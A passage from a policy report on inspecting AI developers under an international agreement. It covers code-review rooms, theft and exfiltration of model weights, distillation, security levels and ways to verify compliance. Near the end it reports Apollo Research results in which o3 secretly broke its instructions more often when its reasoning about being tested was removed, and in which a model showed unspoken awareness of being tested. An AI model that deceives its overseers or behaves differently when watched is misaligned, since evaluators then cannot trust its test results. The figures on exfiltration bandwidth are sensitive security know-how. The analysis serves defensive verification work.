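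Huawei could also slow the reviewers down without breaking any confidentiality rule. In 2020, six of the nine hardware items the centre had requested arrived later than agreed, although the board found that this did no harm. The board was more concerned that a contractual matter limited which products the NCSC could choose to examine. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year and was satisfied. The audits did not cover access to the building or its computers, so they are weak evidence that Huawei's secrets were safe there.

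A change in American policy eventually undermined the centre. In 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei, and the NCSC feared it could no longer vouch for some products. Britain later ordered network operators to remove Huawei equipment in stages. The last deadline is the end of 2027, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament's *Huawei* (2024). The government has since ended the oversight committee, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

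### When a company can say no

Microsoft decides which governments may read its code. In 2004 it considered about 60 eligible, mainly those whose laws and policies would discourage the government itself from taking Microsoft's intellectual property, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Government Source Code Review Program Expanded to Office* (2004). Microsoft now offers officials a read-only website and four secure buildings called Transparency Centers for deeper inspection. Microsoft's *Online Access to Source Code* says that agencies usually have to study the code online before they visit a center.

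Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, also runs transparency centres, where visitors can look at its code, software updates and rules for detecting threats. It forbids them to change anything and says it will report abuse to the local police. The US Commerce Department still banned the sale of Kaspersky's software in the US in June 2024. A visitor can judge only the code in the room, but the US government was worried about what Russia might force the company to do later, for instance through an update.

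The hardest case is a government that a company distrusts but wants to sell to. Russia required reviews of foreign security software before approving it for sale, and said it was looking for backdoors left by Western spies. Fortune's *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017), a Reuters investigation, reported that one Russian defence agency approved 13 products after such reviews between 1996 and 2013, and 28 in the next three years. IBM, Cisco, SAP and others agreed to the reviews and held them in secure rooms from which the Russians could not copy code. Cisco also searched its own code for weaknesses before showing it.

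One of these reviews, in 2016, covered ArcSight, a program that alerted the Pentagon to attacks on its networks. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which then owned ArcSight, let a Moscow company called Echelon examine it at a site outside Russia. HPE supervised closely and said that no code had left the building. But reviewers can remember the flaws they find, and Echelon's president told Reuters that he had to report flaws to the Russian government, though only after telling the developer and getting its permission. Fortune's *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017) adds that Echelon's directors had claimed to find vulnerabilities in half of the software they reviewed.

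None of the people Reuters interviewed knew of a hack that such a review had made possible, though it would be hard to trace one to a review. Symantec, an American security company, still stopped cooperating with one testing laboratory that it judged too close to the Russian state, and gave up most of its Russian business. McAfee ended all reviews for foreign governments in 2017, according to Fortune's *McAfee’s Latest Decision Could Change the Way Foreign Governments Conduct Cyber Warfare* (2017), and ArcSight's new owner restricted reviews by "high-risk" governments.

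The Pentagon's network agency said that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had never told it about the ArcSight review. The company had weighed its own risk against sales, while an important customer unknowingly carried part of the risk. Congress responded with a law requiring Pentagon suppliers to disclose when they have shown code to foreign governments. The Pentagon got only as far as proposing detailed rules, which it did in 2024 in its *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement*. An AI company whose model runs on military networks would raise the same concern if it admitted foreign inspectors.

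### What an American court demands of readers

Companies that sue each other over software often need to read each other's code. Many of these cases go to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, whose district includes Silicon Valley. The court's model order, the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*, sets out how each side can read the other's code. The source-code terms are optional, and the two sides can adapt them.

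Only the other company's outside lawyers and hired experts may read the code, not its engineers or in-house lawyers. An expert must not have worked for either side or for a competitor, and must not expect to. The code's owner gets the expert's CV and a list of everyone who has paid for the expert's professional work in the past five years, and then has 14 days to object. If the two sides cannot settle the objection, a judge decides, and the owner has to prove that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need.

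The readers view the source code on a computer with no network connection in a secured room, normally at the office of the owner's lawyers. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure that they don't copy anything. This limit matters because the readers' searches would reveal what their side suspects. An arms inspector has the same reason to keep a line of inquiry private.

Readers can ask for paper copies of short passages they need for court documents, but not just to read the code more comfortably. They may not scan the pages. They must lock the paper away and keep a record of everyone who has seen the code. Within 60 days of the end of the case, they must return or destroy what they have and confirm this in writing, but lawyers can keep archive copies of court papers and experts' reports, even if these contain secrets.

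Anyone who has read the code may also be barred from working on patents in the same field until two years after the case ends. Without this rule, a lawyer who had seen a competitor's unpublished design could write a client's patent to cover it. The bar doesn't apply to an expert who uses a remembered idea in ordinary engineering work, but the general duty of secrecy forbids that use until the owner or the court lifts the duty.

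Each expert signs a promise under penalty of perjury and accepts the court's authority, even after the case is over. An expert who breaks the promise can be punished for contempt of court. The other side can also challenge an owner's secrecy label, and the owner then has to persuade the judge that the label is justified.

### Reading OpenAI's training data

Courts have already used this kind of room for AI. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, agreed terms for their representatives to examine its training data at its San Francisco office. Futurism reported that OpenAI had never shown the data to an outsider before. Visitors signed non-disclosure agreements and left their phones and cameras outside. According to TechStory, they could type notes on a computer in the room but not copy training data into them, and OpenAI's staff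 supervised the transfer of the notes at the end of each day. Lawyers for the New York Times examined the code behind ChatGPT under similar secrecy (Currier, 2024, *Why The New York Times' lawyers are inspecting OpenAI's code*).

No theft from these rooms is publicly known, but in one case reviewers lost work because the company under review controlled the machines. OpenAI gave its opponents, the New York Times and the Daily News, two virtual machines (simulated computers) to search its training data for their articles. OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased search data from one of the machines, and *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* (Yadav, 2024) reports that the newspapers had to redo weeks of work.

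The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) reports that the newspapers and other publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI in July 2026. They accused it of misleading the court for two years about its ability to search its training data and the logs of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in the case, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* shows that the two sides were still filing papers in the autumn. Even if the publishers are wrong, they needed two years and an employee's sworn testimony to make the argument. An inspector with a few days on site would have little chance of discovering that a search tool was incomplete.

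The court started with a locked room but later required OpenAI to hand over large amounts of material. OpenAI resisted an order to produce 20 million user conversations with identifying details removed, citing its users' privacy, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. Those users were not part of the lawsuit and had no say in it. In March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logged outputs and parts of its president's journal, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. A company negotiating an inspection treaty would want to know whether inspectors could escalate their demands in the same way.

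### How Samsung learned Apple's licence terms

The best-known failure of a protective order happened in the same Californian court. Apple sued Samsung over smartphone patents and had to disclose confidential licence agreements with Nokia and other companies. Only Samsung's outside lawyers and experts were allowed to see the terms. In March 2012 Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, was supposed to black out the terms in an expert's report before sharing it with Samsung. A junior lawyer missed some of them, and the firm put the report on a server that Samsung's staff could access. At least 50 Samsung employees, including executives who negotiated licences, received the information.

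The leak became known more than a year later. Nokia said that a Samsung executive had recited the terms of Nokia's licence with Apple at a negotiation in June 2013 and remarked that all information leaks.

Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal ordered Quinn Emanuel to pay Apple's and Nokia's legal costs, about $2 million. He refused harsher penalties because nobody had proved that the firm or Samsung deliberately misused the information. The payment was a real punishment for a law firm that depends on clients trusting it with secrets.

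The secret leaked through an expert's report, after the original agreements had been handled properly. An inspectorate would have the same weakness, because its staff write reports on what they saw and others then remove the sensitive parts. However secure the room was, someone in a hurry can miss a sensitive passage. The Samsung report also went to people whose job was to negotiate against the companies it described, which made a small error unusually damaging.

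### Clean teams before a merger

Two competitors that have agreed to merge must keep competing until the deal closes, but the buyer needs to know the other firm's costs, prices and customers to judge its value. If their sales managers swapped price lists, the firms could use the lists to stop competing early, and each would know how to undercut the other if the deal failed.

The companies therefore sign an agreement that names the members of a clean team. Most are outside lawyers, accountants and consultants. Employees can join if they have no part in pricing, sales or strategy, and some firms bring back retired managers. The members usually work in an online data room that records which files each person opens. They might calculate how much the merged company would save on supplies. Antitrust lawyers check the team's report before it goes to management.

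Clean-team reports combine data so that nobody can identify a single customer. American antitrust agencies once published a rule of thumb for health-care price surveys, and lawyers in other industries borrowed it. Each figure had to use data more than three months old from at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25 per cent. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, partly because modern software can extract more from combined data.

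Comparing two summaries can also reveal one customer's price. Suppose one report says that ten customers pay an average of $50 per unit, and a later one says that nine of them pay an average of $48. The ten prices add up to $500 and the nine to $432, so the remaining customer pays $68. Repeated AI inspections could leak information in the same way. If a data centre reported its total computing time for customers every month, a sudden drop after one large customer left would reveal roughly how much that customer had used. Whoever approves a summary therefore has to compare it with every earlier one.

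If the merger fails, employees who served on the clean team usually have to stay out of jobs, such as pricing, where they could use what they learned. These cooling-off periods often last six months to a year and sometimes longer. They suit information that goes out of date quickly, such as prices.

Competition authorities punish companies that share information too freely. In 2018 the European Commission fined Altice, a telecoms group, €124.5 million for taking control of PT Portugal before it had permission. Among other things, Altice had received detailed commercial secrets outside any confidentiality agreement. European courts later reduced the fine to about €115 million. The largest such penalty in the United States is $5.6 million, which three oil companies agreed to pay in January 2025 in a case that also involved both early control and shared information.

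Altice had skipped the safeguards, so its case is weak evidence of how often a properly run clean team leaks. Such leaks rarely become public, because the two companies can settle privately, and if the merger goes through, the buyer owns the secrets and nobody has a reason to complain. A foreign inspector's government will never own the company, so it lacks a prospective buyer's reason to protect the value of what the inspector sees.

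### What a foreign inspector would lack

In these arrangements, the owner or its lawyers usually control the equipment, few people read the material, and someone checks or records what leaves. Readers often accept limits on their later work, and a court or a contract makes the rules enforceable. The table compares a court case with an inspection that follows the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Safeguard | Court-ordered code review | Inspection under the Convention |
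|---|---|---|
| Owner's equipment | Offline computer in a supervised room | Sensitive papers can stay locked up at the site |
| Few, vetted readers | The company can object to an expert, and a judge decides | Only the government can object, and not once an inspection has been announced |
| Control of what leaves | Limited printouts and a record of readers | The host gets copies, but inspectors can send coded messages |
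| Limits on later work | Often a two-year bar on related patent work | A continuing duty of secrecy |
| Enforcement | Contempt of court and orders to pay costs | Staff discipline, and national courts only if the organisation waives immunity |

A treaty could explicitly require a review room and copy the other physical arrangements without much difficulty. Vetting inspectors would be harder. An American company can reject a competitor's former employee as an expert because American records show where that person has worked, but it would struggle to find out whether a foreign official had informal ties to a developer or an intelligence service. Showing inspectors the code might also require a change in the law because, according to the model order, releasing technical data to foreign nationals can fall under export controls.

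Limits on inspectors' later work would be even weaker. Suppose a Chinese inspector reads an American developer's training code in California and joins a laboratory in Beijing a year later. An expert in a lawsuit who did this would have signed a promise to an American court. The court could do little to an expert who stayed in China, but it could make the company that hired the expert pay, or rule against the company on part of the case. Protective orders work across borders in large part because of this threat to the hiring company. An international inspectorate would not face the same threat because it is not a party to a lawsuit, and the inspector's home government may welcome the knowledge the inspector brings back.

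A treaty would also remove a company's option to refuse. Symantec gave up sales in Russia rather than allow source-code review, and Microsoft can leave a government out of its review programme, but a developer under a treaty would have to admit whichever inspectors its government had accepted.

The Banbury centre avoided some of these problems by employing reviewers who were subject to local law and had no diplomatic immunity. An AI treaty could likewise use foreign reviewers without immunity in the United States, so that a company could sue anyone who stole its code, or prosecutors could charge them. But those reviewers would also lack the protection that immunity gives an inspector who is about to report a violation.

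## Why are model weights harder to protect than a chemical process?

A review room protects source code fairly well because readers can leave only with what they remember or write down. Nobody could memorise a large model's weights, since just reading one trillion of them at one per second would take more than 30,000 years. But an ordinary computer can make a perfect copy of the file in hours.

### A stolen recipe and a stolen file

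A competitor that got the thiodiglycol producer's process diagram and catalyst recipe would know how to make the solvent cheaply, but it would still have to build or convert a plant, buy raw materials and train operators. The operators would have to learn by trial and error whatever the documents leave out.

A thief with a copy of a model's weights can skip almost all of this. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) listed only two further requirements, which were chips to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the file, and chips are easy to rent. At one byte per weight, the trillion-weight model takes up one terabyte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold the model with room to spare. Renting them at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost $48 an hour. RAND cited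 training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

| | Chemical process | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief takes | Diagrams, recipes and operating conditions | A file identical to the original |
| What else the thief needs | A plant, raw materials and experienced staff | Rented chips and the architecture |
| Time until first use | Months or years | Hours or days |
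| Will the owner notice? | Perhaps later, when a rival plant or product appears | Perhaps during the copying, but probably not afterwards |
| Can the owner undo it? | A court may stop a rival's production | Hardly ever, since the thief can make and hide more copies |

Using a stolen chemical process requires a plant with a site, suppliers and customers, any of which might alert the owner, but a spy agency can run a stolen model in private for years. The company may therefore have only one chance to detect the theft, while the weights are being copied. Copying a terabyte over a network produces a burst of traffic that the company can look for, whereas an inspector who memorises a reactor temperature leaves no trace.

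A developer can switch a model off only while it controls every copy. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its Claude models to any foreign person. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. It could not have disabled a stolen copy. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited leaks from Meta in 2023 and from the French developer Mistral in early 2024.

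### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The size of the file is the main thing that makes weights easier to guard. A link that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second would transmit a one-terabyte file (eight trillion bits) in about 2.2 hours. At one megabit (a million bits) per second, the transfer would take about 93 days, so someone using the slower link could send out less than 4 per cent of the file during an 84-hour challenge inspection.

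Developers limit outgoing data to make model weights harder to steal. In May 2025, Anthropic described early limits, along with more than 100 other security controls. Its systems can block a connection that carries an unusual amount of data. The company eventually wants limits low enough that it would probably detect a thief before the weights left, even if the thief had already broken into much of its network.

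RAND suggested a much stricter limit of 400 kilobytes an hour for servers where researchers run their own code on the weights. But it warned that a thief may not need the whole file. A copy that keeps only four bits of each weight is half the size and can still work well. In some designs, different parts of the model handle different inputs, and even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous.

| What the thief copies | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 400 kilobytes per hour |
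|---|---|---|---|
| Full file (1 terabyte) | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 285 years |
| Four-bit copy (500 gigabytes) | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 143 years |
| A quarter of the four-bit copy (125 gigabytes) | 17 minutes | 12 days | 36 years |

The limit has to cover everyone's output combined. RAND also suggested an allowance of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 people eligible. A thief who controlled all 50 accounts could steal the four-bit copy in ten months.

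The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would severely hamper legitimate work. Limiting outgoing data is difficult partly because the company must also send data to paying customers. Models produce text in tokens, which are word fragments of about four bytes each. A one-megabit link carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 people each receiving 50. A data centre with millions of users therefore needs much more outgoing bandwidth, and the company has to make sure that nobody uses it to send out pieces of the weights disguised as answers.

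A network limit also doesn't stop someone from copying the weights onto a memory card, which can hold a terabyte and is smaller than a postage stamp. During an inspection, the host would have to keep storage devices away from the machines. Inspectors' instruments would be a particular worry because they might need to connect to the equipment that holds the weights.

### Secrets that fit in a sentence

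Suppose a company's most valuable discovery is that a model learns better if the hardest mathematics problems come in the last tenth of its training. Writing that down takes about 100 bytes. Under the 400-kilobyte limit, the full weights file would take 285 years to get out, but this sentence would take about a second, and an inspector could also just remember it.

Algorithmic secrets range from ideas that take a few sentences to explain to ones that need tens of thousands of lines of code, according to Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They found no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to protect. Experts at their workshop said that some of the most important ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They also thought that attackers at every skill level could readily exploit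 people and sloppy procedures.

Weights and algorithmic secrets therefore need different protection. The main threat to weights is a device that could copy them, so the host should control drives, cables and instruments, and can worry less about what inspectors hear. Inspectors are most likely to learn an algorithmic secret from a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so the host has to limit whom they talk to and what they read. Searching their bags on the way out would achieve little.

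Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing research into compartments so that few employees know everything. An inspection could undo this, because inspectors checking how a company trained a model would want to speak to someone who understands the whole run, or to people from several compartments. In the second case, the inspectors might learn more about the company's methods than most of its staff know.

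An algorithmic secret is otherwise much like a chemical process. A thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use it, but could sell it to someone who has them. The Convention lets inspectors read sensitive papers on site and requires them to keep the contents confidential, which would work reasonably well for such a secret. A leak could still do more harm than the loss of one model, because a good training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Someone who steals weights may also learn some of the methods that produced them.

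### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can obtain part of a model's ability without the weights or the training code. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions, records its answers and trains another model to give similar ones. This takes far less computing power than the original training because the answers reflect some of what the model learned. The copy is usually weaker, especially if it is much smaller than the original.

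In July 2026, Anthropic said distillation could not give China models equal to the best American ones but could bring it within a few months of them. IFP cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the US lead. The companies behind these estimates want governments to act against distillation, so their figures may be high, but distillation does happen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers abuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and the only case involving its most capable classes of model was distillation.

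A copier needs relatively few answers. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement in a high-risk area such as coding, cyberattacks or biology. At 5,000 tokens each, 10,000 transcripts would total 200 megabytes. The one-megabit link that would take 93 days to transfer the weights could transfer these transcripts in 27 minutes.

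A generous testing allowance in an inspection agreement could therefore leak a model's capabilities. If inspectors could ask a model 20,000 questions and take the full answers home, they would have twice the number of transcripts in Anthropic's definition. Answers to safety-testing questions would probably be less useful for training a copy than answers to questions chosen for training, but inspectors working for a rival government could choose questions that served both purposes.

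The host could reduce this risk by having inspectors mark the answers on site and leave with only the scores. It could also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy. Anthropic shows users only a summary of the reasoning. According to ai.rud.is, the company's own tests found that its defences clearly reduced how much a copy improved at coding and cyberattacks, but results in biology were mixed. Inspectors might object to hidden reasoning, because they would want to read all of it when checking whether a model is deceptive.

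### How well companies guard their weights

In 2024, RAND proposed five security levels for weights, each defined by the attackers a company could probably stop. The levels are cumulative, and the table gives one or two typical measures for each.

| Level | Attackers | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Passwords, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops |
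| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a network with no outside connection |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Two years later, companies are still well short of it, and IFP says they cannot currently prevent a well-resourced state from stealing their weights. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as ai.rud.is describes it, says its protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown ways of breaking in. Anthropic believes no leading developer is secure against those insiders and states. This puts the company at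 roughly SL3 against outsiders and somewhat lower against its own staff.

Progress is slow. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype to see how its work would run under extreme security, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It aims to strengthen its systems more broadly by July 2027. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for running models at SL5, using links that can physically carry data in only one direction. IFP quotes RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a small demonstration and $277–345 million for a full-scale version. Those sums are modest for a leading developer, so lost convenience and the years of work may be bigger obstacles than money. The US government's guidance was still a voluntary draft in August, according to *A New Framework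 for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

If a rival state can already steal the weights over the internet, keeping its inspectors out protects them less than it seems to. But remote theft takes skill and may fail, and an inspector's knowledge of the site could help the next attempt. A company would have good reason to want better security before the first inspection, whoever the inspectors were.

### Encryption and a short shelf life

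Weights are easier to protect than a chemical process in some ways. A company can encrypt the file while it is stored or moving between machines, and a thief who copies it without the key gets nothing useful. The weights are exposed when a chip decrypts them for use. Newer chips can do this inside a sealed area. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 overwhelmingly saw this as an important next step, though it was not then ready for everyday use.

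Engineers can run a model without anyone seeing its trillion weights. A reactor's operators, by contrast, need to see its temperature, so the screen that shows it may have to be covered during a visit. RAND suggested letting no more than 20 people copy the weights, and inspectors would not need to be among them if the checks could be done without the file leaving the site.

Stolen weights also lose their commercial value quickly. IFP estimated in 2026 that Chinese models and models with freely downloadable weights were about eight months behind the best American ones. A thief selling access to a stolen model would soon be competing with comparable free models. An unreleased model would stay valuable for longer, but probably not for the decades that a good chemical process can. Algorithmic secrets are less predictable, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some to give an advantage for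 weeks and others for years.

The danger of misuse does not fade in the same way when a better model appears, because it depends on what the older model can do. A model that could help someone make a dangerous virus could still do so after its developer had replaced it, and a thief could run it without the original safeguards or monitoring. The extra harm from a leak does shrink once anyone can download an equally capable model. Until then, a leak takes away time that other people could have used to prepare.

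How much the delay helps depends on the threat. Software companies can use a few months to find and fix many of the flaws that a model might exploit. Biological defences take longer because someone has to develop, manufacture and distribute vaccines and protective equipment, and IFP expects AI to speed up attackers there more than defenders. The evidence that AI helps novices make biological weapons is disputed. IFP notes that the measured effect was not significant in mid-2025, though models have improved since. If the risk is real, a government may need to keep a model's weights secret long after the company stops earning money from them.

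## Which AI rules can be checked without access to the weights?

Inspectors can use a model's weights in a check without anyone obtaining a copy. Chatbot customers do something similar when they ask a question, because the weights produce the answer but stay on the company's servers. For each rule, an agreement therefore has to settle both whether the check uses the weights and whether anyone gets a copy.

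Inspectors could have four kinds of access:

- With no model access, they look only at chips, cables, power use and records.
- With black-box access, they ask the model questions and read its answers.
- With white-box access, they also examine or alter what happens inside the model, normally on the company's machines.
- With a sealed machine, they see only an agreed result, such as pass or fail, as with the information barriers for warheads. The machine reads the weights, but they don't.

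| Rule | Evidence that would settle it | Access inspectors need | Does the check use the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on chips or data-centre size | Chip counts, supply records and a search for hidden sites | None | No |
| Cap on training compute | An account of nearly all chip time, with samples of the declared work run again | None for rough estimates, a sealed machine for the samples | Only for the samples |
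| No training at a site that serves models | Slow links between groups of chips, and a record of traffic | None, or a sealed machine if inspectors doubt the record | Usually not |
| The deployed model is the tested one | A match between customers' answers and the weights registered for the test | A sealed machine | Yes |
| A required danger test | Proof that the right model took the test, and its results | Black-box at least, white-box if a good result has to be convincing | Yes |
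| Limits on training data or methods | Data, code and records of the training run | A sealed machine if software can apply the rule, otherwise people who read the code | Usually |
| No hidden dangerous aims | No agreed test exists; clues come from the model's internal activity, its training and its use inside the company | White-box, plus training records | Yes |

None of these checks requires a person to take the weights away. The last two may require a person to learn algorithmic secrets.

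### Rules about chips and computing power

A cap on chips is the easiest rule to check confidentially, because the verifier doesn't need to know what the chips compute. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier needs only a declaration of who owns the chips and assurance that nobody is hiding more. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

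Hidden chips are the main weakness. Developers can increasingly split a training run among distant sites, so Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres. Tracking is easier because few companies make advanced chips, but chips sold before the agreement would be harder to trace.

For a cap on training compute, inspectors also need to know how the company used its chips. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips could pass the cap of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 29 days, which is about 6.9 million chip-hours. Inspectors don't have to identify every job at the site. They have to account for enough chip time that the remainder is too small for a violation:

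| Period and sites | Chip-hours available | Share inspectors must account for |
|---|---|---|
| One site for 90 days | 21.6 million | 68 per cent |
| One site for a year | 87.6 million | 92 per cent |
| Ten sites working together for a year | 876 million | More than 99 per cent |

Inspectors can use power meters and network monitors without any access to the model, but these give only estimates. An estimate with a 5 per cent error might be acceptable for one site over 90 days but useless for ten sites over a year. For firmer evidence, a machine that both sides trust could repeat samples of the declared work. The machine would use the weights, but the inspectors would learn only whether the results matched.

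A ban on training at a site that serves models may be easier to check, because chips exchange far more data when training a model together than when serving one. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need to enter the site and monitor the links, but would not need to see any code.

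If each group's outside link carries 10 megabits per second, the group can send about 310,000 tokens a second at four bytes per token, or 2,400 from each chip. Several groups training a trillion-weight model together, however, would have to exchange about two terabytes of updates at a time. Each exchange would take 18 days, and an ordinary training run needs many thousands of exchanges. One group working alone would need about six years to reach the cap.

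Compression and new training methods can reduce how much data groups have to exchange, so the limit would need regular revision. The site could also supply answers for distillation elsewhere, since a single group could send out 108 gigabytes of text a day. Inspectors could not detect this from the slow links, because the chips do the same work whether the text goes to a customer or into a training set.

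A complete record of traffic would make such cheating harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system in which the verifier stores a timestamped fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves the data centre. The verifier can later require the company to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints.

### Rules about the model itself

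Suppose a rule requires a company to deploy the same model that passed a test. To check this, inspectors need to compare the answers customers actually received with what the approved weights would have produced. Asking the public product some questions isn't enough. Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest company might recognise inspectors by their questions or internet addresses and send those questions to the approved model.

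The company could register a fingerprint of the weights before the test, and a sealed machine or a mathematical proof could link later answers to that fingerprint. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one such proof but assumes the registered fingerprint is correct, so someone still has to establish that the testers had the right model.

This check also requires the company to store customers' prompts, which may include medical records or government secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier choose a small random sample using only the prompts' fingerprints. The company would then store that sample and could delete the rest.

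If a rule only requires a company to run an agreed danger test and report the score, inspectors need to know that the company tested the right model and that nobody altered the result. They could confirm both with a sealed machine. If the rule instead prohibits dangerous models, a good score may not be enough to show that the company has complied.

If a model gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 questions about biological weapons, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that it would give dangerous answers to fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such questions. This holds only if the questions resemble what an attacker would ask and the model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use. A dangerous answer, however, is strong evidence even if the inspectors had little access.

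Testers usually learn more if they can choose each question based on the last answer. Baker and colleagues compare three ways to run a test inside a sealed system. Fixed software leaks least, but its designers have to foresee every case. Human auditors can adapt, but they learn something from every intermediate result. AI auditors could adapt and then have their memories wiped. In 2025 it was unclear when AI agents would be good enough for this. They have improved a lot since, and the harder problem may now be finding one that two rival governments would both trust.

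Software can search training data for banned material, such as certain biological sequences, without showing the data to a person. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check the training run itself. Sealed hardware reloads one block of the run, repeats its steps and returns only pass or fail.

Checks made without access to the weights suit rules about most of a model's training data. Baker and colleagues say their methods could verify a rule covering 90 per cent of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because someone could break the stricter rule with very little computing power. This gap is serious if the concern is a small set of dangerous biological data.

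Many rules about methods are hard to check automatically. To enforce a ban on training models to conceal their reasoning, for example, someone would have to judge what the training code rewards. That person wouldn't need the weights but would learn how the company trains its models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check limits on research and warns that such work could also help people evade those limits.

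### What the verification reports promise

Three reports conclude that, under certain conditions, states could check many of these rules while keeping models confidential. None says that the full system for doing so exists.

Baker and colleagues cover AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. They do not promise to detect a small training run or a small group using a powerful model. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in the chips, devices that read network traffic, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The last three rely on people and could start soon, but they would work less well if the people involved in a violation stayed loyal and lied well. States could not rely on the first three, which are technical, until hostile experts had tried to break them.

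The report also allows an exception to confidentiality when the evidence is ambiguous. The verifier can then ask for more intrusive checks, and as a last resort inspectors would read the company's code directly. An honest company with confusing records could therefore lose some of the protection that made the agreement acceptable.

Harack and colleagues assume that verification will be difficult because developers can train models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and because rapid progress in algorithms lets them do more with the same chips. Even so, they expect their scheme for verifying data-centre computing to work within five years of serious effort. It would require special verification hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could use for private computations. Neither side can build that separate centre alone, so the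 timetable depends on politics as well as engineering.

In their report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, though one kind of monitoring device for existing chips could be ready after less than two years of design and testing. They argue that states could often make up for missing technology by allowing more physical access. Companies would therefore probably have to reveal more under an urgent agreement than under one made after the research was done.

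MIRI updated these conclusions in 2026. Its *Summary* still describes chip counting as possible almost immediately, but says that AI capabilities are growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. A sealed machine would not solve this, because a poor test can give the wrong answer even when it is run correctly.

The technical work had received little funding by 2025. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices, and expected another $2–10 million for hardware methods generally. These sums are small for equipment that has to withstand a major state, so the timescales of a few years are better read as estimates for a much larger programme.

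### Why auditors want to look inside

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who see only a model's answers can miss serious problems. With white-box access, auditors can try stronger attacks, retrain the model slightly to see what it could do, and study its internal activity. Casper and colleagues also asked for information about how the company built and used the model. They proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks, and did not demand copies of the weights.

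The argument has become stronger since then because newer models often recognise when they are being tested. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes an experiment with o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model. Apollo measured how often o3 secretly broke its instructions. The rate was 13.2 per cent when researchers left the model's reasoning alone and 24.2 per cent when they removed the passages in which it considered that it might be in a test. In another comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

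An inspector with black-box access would have seen only the lower figure of 13.2 per cent and could not have run the experiment, which required editing the model's reasoning as it worked. Apollo also cites tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in which the model's written output mentioned that it might be in a test 0.8 per cent of the time, while readings of its internal activity suggested unspoken awareness 6.5 per cent of the time. The second figure is less certain because it depends on researchers interpreting the activity correctly, but it is still a good reason not to rely on what a model writes.

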